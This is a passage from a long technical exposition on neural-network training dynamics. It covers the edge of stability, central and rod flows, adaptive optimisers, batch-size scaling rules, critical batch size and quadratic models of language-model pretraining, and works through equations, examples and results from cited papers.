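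A loss with three weights is enough to show it:

L(x, y, z) = 50yx² − 0.03y − 0.04z

The curvature along x is 100y, so y controls the sharpness and z has no effect on it. With η = 0.01, one step of gradient descent gives

x(next) = (1 − y)x

y(next) = y + 0.0003 − 0.5x²

z(next) = z + 0.0004

Suppose y is just below 2 (a sharpness just below 200) and x is small but not zero. At first y rises by about 0.0003 per step. Once y passes 2, x changes sign at every step and grows, by 5 per cent per step when y = 2.05. When x² exceeds 0.0006, the term 0.5x² outweighs the steady rise of 0.0003 and y begins to fall. After y drops below 2, x shrinks and y can rise again.

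### Deriving the central flow

The exact sequence of jumps is hard to analyse, and often chaotic when several eigenvalues are at the threshold. Cohen, Damian and colleagues argue that the average path is much simpler. Over many jumps x averages to zero, while x² averages to some variance σ². Averaging the expanded gradient removes the middle term and gives a smooth path for the centre:

dw/dt = −η [∇L + ½σ²∇S]

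Time is measured here in steps of gradient descent. This is gradient flow with an added penalty on sharpness, and only σ² is still unknown. To find it, they calculate how fast the sharpness changes along the path:

dS/dt = −η⟨∇S, ∇L⟩ − ½ησ²|∇S|²

The angle brackets denote a dot product. The first term is progressive sharpening, which is positive when lowering the loss raises the sharpness. The second is the reduction caused by the jumps. In experiments the sharpness stays near 2/η, so the two must cancel on average, which leaves only one possible value:

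σ² = −2⟨∇S, ∇L⟩ / |∇S|²

For the loss with three weights, this formula gives σ² = 0.0006, the value of x² at which y stops rising. Putting σ² back into the equation for the path gives

dw/dt = −η [∇L − (⟨∇S, ∇L⟩/|∇S|²)·∇S]

The bracket contains the gradient of the loss minus its component along ∇S. The weights therefore keep moving downhill, but only in directions that leave the sharpness unchanged. In the example, y stays at 2 and z grows as before. If following the gradient would lower the sharpness, no penalty is needed, so σ² is zero and the path leaves the edge. The complete rule, which Cohen, Damian and colleagues call the central flow, is gradient flow confined to the region where S ≤ 2/η.

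When several Hessian eigenvalues are at the threshold 2/η, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ². Σ must be positive semidefinite, keep every Hessian eigenvalue from rising above 2/η, and include jumps only along eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is at the threshold. These conditions determine Σ uniquely, and a computer can find it by solving a small optimization problem at each moment.

Experiments show that the sharpness stays at 2/η. The derivation of the central flow imposes this as a condition and calculates the path that follows. Self-stabilization explains why the sharpness should stay there, but the derivation doesn't prove that it will.

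### A speed and a limit on curvature

In the central flow, the learning rate η multiplies the whole right-hand side, which sets the speed, and limits the sharpness to 2/η, which determines where the path can go. In the example, doubling η to 0.02 makes z grow twice as fast per step but holds y at 1 instead of 2. According to Cohen, Damian and colleagues, the gain in speed usually matters more than the tighter limit in full-batch training, so larger learning rates tend to lower the loss faster, up to the point where training diverges.

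The limit slows the decrease in loss. In the example, gradient flow lowers the loss by 0.000025 per step while both y and z can grow, but by only 0.000016 once y has to stay at 2. Cohen, Damian and colleagues prove that, in general, the loss never rises along the central flow but falls no faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point.

The loss that an experimenter sees during training is higher than the loss at the centre, because the weights spend their time on the walls of a valley and not on its floor. With one unstable direction, the average measured loss is

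L(centre) + σ²/η

In the example, the extra loss is 0.06. This explains how the measured loss can go up and down while the network makes steady progress. The loss at the centre is also similar to the loss after the learning rate is annealed, so some of the drop during annealing can occur without gradient noise. In full-batch training, annealing also raises the limit on sharpness, which lets the weights enter regions they could not enter at a higher η.

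### How well the central flow predicts training

Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested the central flow by starting it and gradient descent from the same weights and measuring the distance between them. For the vision transformer, this distance stayed small over thousands of steps, while the distance between gradient descent and ordinary gradient flow grew large after the sharpness reached 200. The calculated variance also matched the size of the jumps. While three directions were unstable, it matched in each one, even though the individual jumps looked erratic.

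The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curves of several other architectures at various learning rates. This is stronger evidence than a fitted curve would be, because the equation has no fitted constants. It uses the learning rate the experimenter chose and the network's gradients and curvatures. An earlier correction to gradient flow, which penalizes the squared size of the gradient, helped slightly below the threshold and failed above it.

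The central flow becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows. On some problems, higher-order terms in the expansion make its estimate of Σ slightly wrong, and the error accumulates over a long run. Large spikes in the loss can also make it inaccurate. Both problems were more common with cross-entropy than with mean squared error, which is a drawback for applying the results to language models. The derivation also doesn't cover minibatch training, which is the subject of the next section.

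Simulating the flow takes much more computation than ordinary training because it requires the top eigenvectors of the Hessian at every moment. It is useful because it shows what the settings do.

### Optimizers that adapt their step size

For RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, the learning rate turns out to have a different role. Cohen, Damian and colleagues first study a simplified version with one step size for all weights. It keeps a running average ν of the squared length of the gradient and takes steps of η/√ν times the gradient. The stability condition now applies to this effective step size, so at the edge

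η/√ν = 2/S

The effective step size is therefore the largest stable one for the current sharpness S. If S is 400, for example, the step size is 0.005 whatever the value of η. When the steps are too long, the weights jump further and the gradients grow, which raises ν and shortens the steps again, so the optimizer never has to measure the sharpness.

Since η no longer sets the effective step size, it affects the average path only through σ², the strength of the sharpness penalty. In the simplest case, the optimizer keeps only the latest gradient, so every step has length η. Almost all of that length goes across the valley, so the weights sit about η/2 from the centre and σ² is about η²/4. Doubling η therefore makes the penalty four times as strong. Unlike in gradient descent, S has no fixed limit.

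A stronger penalty slows training at first, because part of each step goes into lowering the sharpness, but later speeds it up, because lower sharpness allows longer steps. Cohen, Damian and colleagues call this mechanism acceleration via regularization. They checked it with a modified flow that kept the step size of 2/S but had no sharpness penalty. On Mamba, a network for sequences, the modified flow was ahead at first but later fell behind.

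The full version of RMSProp keeps a separate running average for every weight. Its central flow shows that, at the edge of stability, the step sizes solve an optimization problem that involves the Hessian, although the algorithm computes only gradients. On a residual network trained on part of CIFAR-10, this flow still followed the optimizer's average path after the ordinary continuous approximation had left that path.

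### When the central flow becomes exact

Taking the learning rate η to zero justifies gradient flow but not the central flow, because the sharpness then never reaches 2/η, which goes to infinity. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) instead keeps η fixed and uses a loss of the form g + εh, where g forms a valley, h slopes along its floor, and ε is small. This makes the valley steep compared with the slope of its floor.

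The motion then has three separate time scales. The weights jump across the valley at every step, the sharpness completes a cycle of self-stabilization in about 1/√ε steps, and the centre moves noticeably along the valley in about 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.0001, the last two take roughly 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε goes to zero, the jumps and the swings in sharpness shrink in proportion to √ε, and the path approaches the central flow.

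Berthier's simplest example resembles the three-weight loss above, but it drops z and adds two terms in x. A cubic term makes the cycles die away, as they tend to do in real networks, and a linear term keeps x from getting stuck at zero. In simulations with η = 0.3, the path moved closer to the central flow as ε decreased from 0.01 to 0.00001.

The calculation shows where the averaging should work, but it isn't a proof, because it matches terms of the same order in ε without bounding the remainder. Here too, the confinement of the sharpness is an assumption. The calculation requires the limiting path to stay in the region where ηS ≤ 2, and Berthier can construct artificial losses for which it doesn't and the central flow fails.

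### Following the cycles

The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η from the moment it arrives there. In real training the sharpness first overshoots and then swings around the threshold, and these swings cause spikes in the loss. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, reproduces them by giving the size of the jumps its own equation. The model has three parts. The centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of a jump, the direction of the jumps turns toward the top eigenvector, and their size x changes according to

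dx/dt = (S − 2/η)·x

where one step of gradient descent takes a time η. If the sharpness is 5 per cent above the threshold, x grows by about 10 per cent per step. A jump that starts at 10⁻⁸, roughly the size of a rounding error, then needs about 145 steps to reach 0.01, and in the meantime the sharpness continues to rise. This delay causes the overshoot. The central flow has no delay, because it recalculates σ² at every moment.

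Marion tested edge flow with four architectures and two losses on small subsets of CIFAR-10. Only one case, a convolutional network with mean squared error, also included the central flow. In that case, the two flows stayed closer to each other than to gradient descent. Both predicted the loss well, but only edge flow reproduced the overshoot and the fading swings that followed. So the central flow seems to lose little accuracy over the long term by leaving out the cycles.

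The cycles matter more for avoiding instability. Edge flow needs a small starting value for x. In a three-layer network, a larger starting value reduced the overshoot and the spike in the loss without changing what happened afterwards. Marion suggests that adding a little noise along the top eigenvector could make large training runs more stable, although nobody in this study tried it at that scale. Dividing each step of the centre into smaller ones also suppressed the spike. At its coarsest, edge flow takes about three times as much computation per step as gradient descent, far less than the central flow.

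*Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) treats two consecutive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod. Writing out two steps of gradient descent shows that the rod's midpoint moves by exactly −η times the average of the gradients at its ends. Rod flow turns this rule into a differential equation and adds another for the rod's length and direction. Because it uses the gradients at the rod's ends, it doesn't need the steps between positions to be small enough for a third-order expansion.

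The difference shows up in a loss with one weight,

L(w) = ½Sw² − ¼Qw⁴

With η = 0.01, S = 250 and Q = 5,000, the curvature at w = 0 is above the threshold of 200. Gradient descent diverged on the first section's parabola with S = 250, but here the fourth-order term flattens the sides of the valley. Regis and Chewi's formula for the squared length of a jump from the centre, (S − 2/η)/Q, gives 0.01, so the weight settles into jumping between −0.1 and 0.1. The centre stays at w = 0, where the sharpness is 250. The central flow can't describe this, because it keeps the sharpness at the centre at or below 200.

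On real networks, rod flow had no consistent advantage over the central flow. It followed gradient descent more closely than the central flow did on a convolutional network, but somewhat less closely on a plain multilayer network and a transformer. Regis and Chewi started these comparisons only after gradient descent had settled at the edge of stability. Marion pointed out that the original rod flow could not follow the transition to that edge.

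### A common derivation and Adam

A later paper explains both the failure at the transition and the relation between the flows. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, start from a function of two points that Litman (2026) had introduced, the edge coupling:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|²/(2η)

Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives w′ = w − η∇L(w), which is one step of gradient descent from w to w′. Setting its derivative with respect to w′ to zero gives a gradient descent step from w′ back to w. Both derivatives are zero only if the weights have stopped moving or alternate between two points forever.

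Moving the midpoint of w and w′ downhill on this function and their half-difference uphill gives rod flow. The central flow comes from the same function when the loss near the midpoint is approximated as quadratic and the covariance of the jumps acts as the force that keeps the sharpness within its limit. In Berthier's terms, rod flow averages over single jumps, and averaging it again over whole cycles gives the central flow.

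The new derivation also corrects rod flow. In the original version, the length of the rod included both the ordinary downhill movement and the jump across the valley. The downhill movement is much larger early in training, and the jump is much larger once training settles at the edge of stability. When the sharpness first crosses the threshold, the two are similar in size, and the quantity that rod flow assumed to be smooth fluctuates from step to step. The corrected version tracks only the jump. It also sets a small minimum length for the rod, because the equation would otherwise shrink it almost to nothing before the sharpness reaches the threshold, which would delay self-stabilization. On a real computer, rounding errors keep the jumps from shrinking that far.

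Regis and Chewi use the same method to derive a central flow for Adam, which the 2024 paper did not have. Adam's momentum changes the threshold. Each new gradient enters the momentum average with weight 1 − β₁, where β₁ is its decay rate, so the limit on the curvature, after dividing by Adam's running averages, is

(2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η)

With the usual β₁ = 0.9, this limit equals 38/η, nineteen times the limit without momentum. When a multilayer network was trained with AdamW at η = 10⁻⁵, the rescaled sharpness levelled off at the correct value in both rod flow and the central flow. Both flows followed the weights more accurately than the continuous approximation that ignores the jumps. The learning rate can thus also be separated from the rest of training for AdamW, the optimizer used to train most language models, although these tests used full batches and much smaller networks.

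### Why the sharpness rises

All of these models assume progressive sharpening. The central flow uses the quantity −⟨∇S, ∇L⟩, the rate at which lowering the loss raises the sharpness, but does not explain why it is usually positive. Progressive sharpening matters because the learning rate limits the path only if the sharpness reaches 2/η. Otherwise, the central flow would be ordinary gradient flow, and the learning rate would affect only the speed along the path.

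In their 2021 experiments, Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness rose less in wider networks, in shallower ones and on easier tasks. With cross-entropy loss, it tended to fall near the end of training, because the loss flattens once predictions are confident and correct. They did not know why the sharpness rises, and five years later Regis and Chewi still listed the cause as unexplained. Until the cause is known, experimenters have to measure the sharpness during training to learn when a particular learning rate begins to change the path.

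## Batch size, gradient noise and the learning rate

Full-batch gradient descent follows the same path every time it starts from the same weights, but minibatch training can follow a different one because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. The batch size B sets the amount of noise in the gradient, and the learning rate η sets how strongly that noise moves the weights. Over a wide range of values, B and η affect the noise in training only through their ratio η/B, so this noise can be studied by varying one number instead of two.

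### The linear rule for SGD

Suppose the gradients of single examples have mean G and variance σ². Averaging over B examples keeps the mean and reduces the variance to σ²/B. Compare k ordinary steps with one step that uses k times the learning rate and k times the batch size. Both process the same number of examples.

| | k steps at η and B | One step at kη and kB |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement | −kηG | −kηG |
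| Variance of the movement | k · η²σ²/B | (kη)² · σ²/(kB) = kη²σ²/B |

Under the linear scaling rule, the learning rate should grow by the same factor as the batch size. One step on a batch k times larger then has nearly the same effect as k small steps, as long as the gradient hardly changes during those small steps. Goyal and colleagues (2017) used the rule to train image classifiers with batches of about 8,000 images.

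If η shrinks toward zero while η/B stays fixed, SGD approaches a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes a smooth path with continuous random jitter:

dw = −∇L dt + √(η/B) · Σ^(1/2) dW

Time t is the sum of the learning rates so far, Σ is the covariance of the gradients of individual examples, and dW is random noise of unit strength. The learning rate η and batch size B appear only as the ratio η/B, which researchers call the temperature of training.

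### The square-root rule for Adam

Adam needs a different rule because it divides each gradient by √v, where v is its running average of squared gradients. For a single weight, v is about G² + σ²/B. When noise dominates, √v is close to σ/√B, so Adam behaves like SGD with a learning rate of η√B/σ. Making the batch k times as large multiplies that effective rate by √k. The linear rule requires a factor of k, so η only has to increase by the remaining factor of √k.

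When the batch size grows by a factor of k, Adam's averages should also cover the same amount of data, so 1 − β is multiplied by k for both decay rates. If the batch grows fourfold, the learning rate doubles, β₁ goes from 0.9 to 0.6 and β₂ from 0.999 to 0.996. The small constant ε shrinks by a factor of √k, as √v does. Malladi and colleagues (2022) derived the square-root rule from a stochastic differential equation for Adam.

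In practice the exponent varies. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, searched for the best learning rate at each batch size B. For Adam and RMSProp, the best rate grew as B raised to a power between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the task, and then became roughly constant.

### Where the continuous picture fails

The parabola from the first section shows one limit exactly. With curvature S and gradient noise of variance σ²/B, each step multiplies the variance V of the weight by (1 − ηS)² and adds η²σ²/B. Setting V equal to its next value and multiplying by S/2 gives the average loss from noise:

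ησ² / (2B(2 − ηS))

For small ηS this is ησ²/(4B), which depends only on η/B, as the SDE predicts. If ηS starts at 0.1, raising the learning rate and batch size tenfold brings ηS to 1 and increases the loss from noise by a factor of 1.9, although η/B is the same. Raising both twentyfold instead brings ηS to 2, and the weight never settles. The SDE has no such limit because it has no individual steps, so it can't describe training near the edge of stability.

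The square-root rule for Adam also fails once the batch is so large that G² outweighs σ²/B, because v then stops depending on batch size. The rule also requires shorter averaging windows as the batch grows, and these can't be shorter than one step. With β₁ = 0.9, a tenfold increase in batch size already requires β₁ = 0, and no value of β₁ works for a larger increase.

The picture also assumes that noise consists of many small fluctuations of similar size. In language models, a rare token can cause a sudden large one. If the token doesn't appear for a long time, Adam's v for its weights decays almost to zero, and the token's next appearance causes a very large step.

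### Trading steps against examples

A larger batch gives a better gradient but costs more to compute. McCandlish and colleagues worked out when it is worth the cost by asking how much one step can lower the loss. To second order, the expected loss after a step along the minibatch gradient is

L − η|G|² + ½η² · (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

where H is the Hessian and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Noise adds to the curvature penalty, so it lowers the best step size:

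η_best = η_max / (1 + B_noise/B), with η_max = |G|²/(GᵀHG) and B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

At batch size B, η_best is a fraction 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of η_max, where B_noise is the gradient noise scale. The drop in loss at η_best is the same fraction of the drop that a full-batch step could achieve. When B is much smaller than B_noise, η_best grows in proportion to B, as in the linear rule. When B is much larger, η_best levels off at η_max. Learning rates tuned for a digit classifier trained with SGD followed this curve.

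One full-batch step's worth of progress therefore takes 1 + B_noise/B minibatch steps, which process B + B_noise examples. Let S_min be the number of steps in the limit of very large batches, and E_min the number of examples in the limit of very small ones. Adding up over a run at constant batch size gives the total steps S and examples E:

S = S_min + E_min/B and E = E_min + B·S_min

Then S/S_min − 1 = E_min/(B·S_min), and E/E_min − 1 is its inverse, so

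(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is B_crit = E_min/S_min, which equals the average noise scale over the run. At this batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps, S_min, and twice the minimum number of examples, E_min.

Take a language model with B_crit = 100,000 tokens that needs at least 10,000 steps, and so at least 1 billion tokens.

| Batch (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed | Best learning rate, as a share of η_max |
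|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 110,000 | 1.1 billion | 0.09 |
| 50,000 | 30,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 2.0 billion | 0.50 |
| 200,000 | 15,000 | 3.0 billion | 0.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,000 | 11 billion | 0.91 |

Increasing the batch size from 10,000 to 50,000 tokens reduces training by 80,000 steps but requires 36 per cent more data. Increasing it from 200,000 to a million tokens reduces training by only 4,000 steps and requires nearly four times as much data.

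### How well the noise scale predicts

Computing B_noise requires the Hessian, so McCandlish and colleagues mostly used the simple noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|², which is the total variance of the gradient divided by its squared length. It equals B_noise if every direction has the same curvature. The squared length of a minibatch gradient averages |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, so measuring it at two batch sizes is enough to estimate both |G|² and tr(Σ). If the average is 5 at a batch size of 1,000 and 1.4 at 10,000, then |G|² is 1 and tr(Σ) is 4,000, so the simple noise scale is 4,000.

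They compared this number with the critical batch size from full training runs, retuning the learning rate at every batch size. The table shows averages over training.

| Task | Unit | Critical batch size | Simple noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | images | 900 | 2,000 |
| ImageNet | images | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| House-number classifier | images | 500 | 4,000 |
| House-number autoencoder | images | 40 | 2 |
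| Billion Word language model | tokens | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Dota, one against one | frames | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

The prediction is useful because the critical batch size varies by a factor of 75,000 across these tasks. But the prediction can be off by a factor of 10 or 20, so a batch size chosen from it still needs testing.

The critical batch size also grows during a run. For the Billion Word model, it was about 700 tokens early in training, far below its average of 100,000 over the run. As the loss falls, the gradient shrinks while its noise stays about the same, so the ratio of noise to gradient rises.

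The noise scale depends on the learning rate as well as the data. When McCandlish and colleagues cut η/B by a factor of 16 partway through a run, the simple noise scale rose by about the same factor. At a lower η/B, or temperature, the weights sit closer to the bottom of the loss valley, where the gradient is smaller. A learning rate that is too low therefore makes the useful batch size look larger than it is.

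### Critical batch size in language models

Newer experiments measure the critical batch size directly. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained transformers of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted the steps each needed to reach a target loss. To avoid fixing the length of each run in advance, they kept the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the weights.

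They fitted the number of steps with a + b/B, the formula for S above. However, they define the critical batch size as the one that needs 20 per cent more data than an efficient small batch, whereas McCandlish and colleagues set the threshold at 100 per cent more. In the worked example, data use reaches 20 per cent above the minimum at a batch of 20,000 tokens, a fifth of B_crit. So two papers can report very different critical batch sizes for the same training curves.

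When Zhang and colleagues increased model size and data together, the critical batch size rose. To separate the two effects, they trained a 302-million-parameter model on up to four times its usual amount of data, then trained models of different sizes on the same 3 billion tokens. Increasing data alone raised the critical batch size about as much as increasing both. With data fixed, the critical batch size grew only as model size to the power 0.087, so a model ten times as large would have a critical batch size 22 per cent larger. Context length and whether models were made wider or deeper had little effect.

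This fits McCandlish and colleagues' finding that, at equal loss, the noise scale of a recurrent language model did not depend on its size. They also expected larger models to have a higher noise scale after the same amount of data, because larger models reach a lower loss. The result fits that expectation less well, since the exponent of 0.087 allows only a small increase.

Zhang and colleagues give separate theoretical reasons for the two results. Very wide networks with suitable scaling train almost identically whatever their width, so their critical batch size can't keep growing as width increases. In linear regression with a power-law spectrum, the critical batch size grows as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent below 0.5 when noise causes most of the error. The data law attributed to their measurements has an exponent of 0.47. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data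 Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses this law, with a 20 per cent safety margin, to set batch sizes for runs of 1 billion to 152 billion tokens.

The tradeoff formula allows very small batches, which waste no data but use parallel hardware poorly. Training with them requires changing the settings that are counted in steps. For example, with β₂ = 0.999, Adam averages squared gradients over about 1,000 steps, which is only 1,000 sequences when each batch is a single sequence. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek et al., 2025) argues that plain SGD can work with such small batches and that gradient accumulation, which imitates a large batch by adding up the gradients of several small ones, is wasteful.

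### Growing the batch instead of lowering the learning rate

Since noise depends on η/B, doubling the batch size should reduce it as much as halving the learning rate. By the linear rule, two SGD steps with learning rate η/2 and batch size B equal one step with η and 2B. If a schedule cuts the learning rate to a quarter for its last 20,000 steps, keeping the learning rate fixed and quadrupling the batch size instead would process the same data in 5,000 steps. Smith and colleagues (2017) found that cutting the learning rate and increasing the batch size had the same effect.

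For Adam, the square-root rule changes how much a larger batch can substitute for a lower learning rate. Two steps at learning rate η/2 and batch size B are equivalent to one step at η/√2 and 2B, so the learning rate still has to fall somewhat as the batch doubles. Keeping the learning rate at η instead of halving it would require a batch size of 4B. Seesaw, a 2025 method by Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, schedules the learning rate and batch size together to speed up training.

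Increasing the batch size during training can also save computation when the noise scale rises. McCandlish and colleagues treat each point in a run as a trade-off between steps and examples. Saving one step by enlarging the batch size B requires B²/B_noise more examples, where B_noise is the noise scale. The run is most efficient when this number stays constant, so B should grow as the square root of the noise scale. If the noise scale is 100 times higher in the second half of training (measured in full-batch steps), this schedule can reduce both steps and examples to 1.77 times their minimum, compared with 2 times at a constant batch size. For the digit classifier, the predicted saving was only about 4 per cent, although some measured savings were larger.

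Enlarging the batch and lowering the learning rate both reduce η/B, but only lowering the learning rate raises the threshold 2/η on the sharpness. Batch growth can therefore replace learning-rate decay only while noise limits progress, so it is important to know when language models are in that regime.

### Pretraining as a chain of quadratic problems

The formulas for noise and critical batch size all assume that the loss is locally quadratic. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, tested how long this holds in a language model. They trained a transformer with 150 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 3 billion tokens of web text. They used Adam on sequences of 1,024 tokens, in batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, and tuned the learning rate for each batch size. The run at batch size 1 took about 2.9 million steps, and the run at 1,024 took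 fewer than 3,000. At every batch size, Adam averaged squared gradients over a moving window equal to 1 per cent of the training data, which is about 29,000 steps at batch size 1 and 29 at 1,024.

They saved the weights θ_k after every 10 per cent of training and continued from each checkpoint with a simpler loss. The linear model replaces the network's output by

f(x; θ_k) + ∇f(x; θ_k)·(θ − θ_k)

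and keeps the ordinary cross-entropy loss. This makes the problem convex, because the features can no longer change. The quadratic model goes further and expands that loss to second order. Its curvature matrix is the Gauss–Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that remains when one ignores the curvature of the network's own outputs. Since this matrix has no negative eigenvalues, the quadratic loss can't fall forever.

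Each continuation kept the optimizer state and learning-rate schedule and lasted another 10 per cent of the original token budget. Meterez and colleagues then put the resulting weights into the real network and measured its loss. The table shows how long the predicted decrease in loss stayed within 10 per cent of the actual decrease, as a percentage of the whole run.

| Batch | Local model | From 10% | From 50% | From 70% | From 80% | From 90% |
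|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 64 | Linear | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 64 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | Linear | 0.3 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | Quadratic | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

Early in training, the linear and quadratic models both fail almost immediately. Near the end, they track the real run for most or all of the window, so the features and curvature must be changing too little then to affect the loss much. The linear model usually stays accurate longer, so some of the quadratic model's error comes from simplifying the cross-entropy rather than from freezing the features.

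These runs used a cosine schedule that ended at a tenth of the peak learning rate. Smaller steps keep the weights closer to the checkpoint, where any smooth loss is nearly quadratic. When Meterez and colleagues instead kept the learning rate constant and averaged the weights, the local models tracked training very poorly. The result therefore supports using quadratic models for the annealing phase of this network, but is much weaker evidence about a long stable phase at a high learning rate.

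### The measured curvature

A quadratic model needs accurate eigenvalues to be informative. Meterez and colleagues estimated them with the Lanczos method, which needs only products of the curvature matrix with vectors and so works without storing the matrix. With 1,200 such products per estimate, they could resolve eigenvalues about a million times smaller than the largest.

At batch sizes of 1 and 64, the spectrum split into two parts. The largest eigenvalues, roughly as many as the 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary, belonged mostly to the last layer. The rest formed a long tail that followed a power law and spread evenly over the layers. At a batch size of 1,024, Adam's rescaling removed the split. The spectrum changed little over the second half of training.

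In the tail of the Gauss–Newton matrix's spectrum, the eigenvalue of mode k fell as about k^(−0.96). This exponent was the same at all three batch sizes, with and without Adam's rescaling. Adam therefore doesn't seem to flatten this part of the spectrum, which it would have to do to change the time exponent in the regression model of scaling. This is some evidence that ordinary optimizers mostly change the constant in a scaling law.

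Another measurement is harder to reconcile with that regression model, whose power law requires the loss in mode k to fall faster than 1/k. Meterez and colleagues found that it fell only as k^(−0.1) to k^(−0.2) for the Gauss–Newton matrix, and as k^(−0.3) to k^(−0.6) for the full Hessian. With exponents this low, most of the remaining loss lies in the late modes, and the theory predicts that the signal still to be learned eventually decays exponentially. Averaging then reduces the remaining noise in proportion to 1/T after T tokens. The measured losses did fall roughly as 1/T toward a floor of 2.50 nats.

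That is far steeper than the Chinchilla data exponent of about 0.37, but the floor and the exponent can compensate for each other here too. The spectra also come from networks that had already trained for some time. Training removes loss from the early modes first, so the exponent could have been higher at the start.

### Two limits on the learning rate

Minibatches lower the parabola's limit of 2/S on the learning rate, because they differ in curvature as well as in gradient. Suppose that the curvature of a single example has mean S and variance s². The expected square of the distance to the minimum then changes at every step by a factor of

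(1 − ηS)² + η²s²/B

apart from a constant contribution from gradient noise, which makes the weight jitter but can't make it diverge. Requiring the factor to stay below 1 gives

η < (2/S) / (1 + (s/S)²/B)

This has the same form as the formula for η_best. With S = 100 and (s/S)² = 64, the limits are as follows.

| Batch | Largest stable η | Largest stable η after doubling the batch |
|---|---|---|
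| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| 64 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| 1,024 | 0.0188 | 0.0194 |

At batch 1, the limit is on η/B, so doubling the batch nearly doubles the stable learning rate. Meterez and colleagues call this limit the stochastic edge of stability. At batch 1,024, the limit on the learning rate is almost exactly 2/S, and a larger batch hardly raises it. This is the deterministic edge that Cohen and colleagues found in full-batch training.

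Finding out which limit applies to a language model requires varying both the learning rate and the batch size. Meterez and colleagues started from the quadratic model at several checkpoints, froze Adam's rescaling, and tried learning rates and batch sizes from a quarter to four times their training values, with ten random orderings of the data. They counted a run as divergent if its loss reached 100 within 10 per cent of the token budget.

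At batch sizes of 1 and 64, the boundary between stable and divergent runs followed a line of constant η/B. In the runs with cosine decay at batch size 1,024, the boundary depended only on η. Halving the learning rate always made the quadratic model stable, so the learning rate at every checkpoint was at most twice the stability limit. An experimenter can therefore describe stability at a given stage of training with η/B alone when batches are small and with η alone when they are large.

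In some cases, training was stable at one setting but diverged when both η and B were halved, contrary to the formula above. The formula describes the average squared distance, which rare extreme runs can make grow even when typical runs are stable. For example, if each step multiplies the distance by 0 or −2 with equal probability, the average squared distance doubles every step, yet almost every run soon reaches zero.

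The test also depended on filtering the data, because freezing Adam's rescaling made the model vulnerable to rare tokens, and nearly every setting diverged after one very large spike. Meterez and colleagues removed the 1 per cent of sequences with the most extreme curvature, so their boundary describes text without those outliers.

### Are small batches at the edge?

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, reach a different conclusion about small batches. They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint they approximated the loss with a quadratic, added just enough curvature to cancel the negative eigenvalues, and simulated a fixed number of steps at several learning rates. They count training as at the edge of stability if the smallest learning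 rate that makes the simulation diverge is close to the one used in training.

Most runs were at the edge for much of training, but a large enough drop in the learning rate took them away from it, leaving the critical rate well above the actual one for the rest of the run. Small batches also took runs away from the edge. On web text, the smallest model was at the edge for more of training at batches of 512 and 1,024 sequences than at 256. Below a threshold batch size, simulations after the early phase stayed bounded at every learning rate tested. Across five datasets, this threshold was higher where the critical batch size was higher, although five points are too few to establish the form of the relation.

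Meterez and colleagues, replying to an earlier workshop version, object that the simulations ran for at most 50 steps. With a small batch size, 50 steps cover few tokens and can miss a slow instability. A distance that grows by 1 per cent per step is 1.6 times as large after 50 steps, but about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. They also point out that changing only the learning rate can't separate instability due to noise from instability due to step size. In their own tests, which ran for a fixed number of tokens, small batches were also near the edge.

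The objection is reasonable, but a longer simulation can run past the point where the quadratic model is accurate. Early in training, Meterez and colleagues' model stops predicting the real loss after less than 1 per cent of the run, yet their stability test follows it for 10 per cent. A slow divergence over that time may never affect the real network, because its curvature changes in the meantime. Their case is strongest for late checkpoints, where the model stays accurate for longer. Cai and colleagues' newer version still reports that the edge disappears at small batches. Repeating their simulations with equal numbers of tokens would show how much of the disagreement comes from the length of the simulations.

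The two groups also disagree about negative curvature. Cai and colleagues found that after warmup, the most negative eigenvalue under Adam's rescaling was at most a tenth the size of the largest positive one. Meterez and colleagues found the two about equal in magnitude at batch size 64, and the negative one much larger in magnitude at 1,024. They suspect the cause is nearly inactive neurons, whose tiny gradients make Adam's rescaling extreme. Cai and colleagues used weight decay and a different estimation method, either of which could contribute to the difference.

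There is less evidence from larger models. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites Kalra and colleagues (2026) as reporting behaviour like the edge of stability in models of up to 7 billion parameters trained with AdamW.

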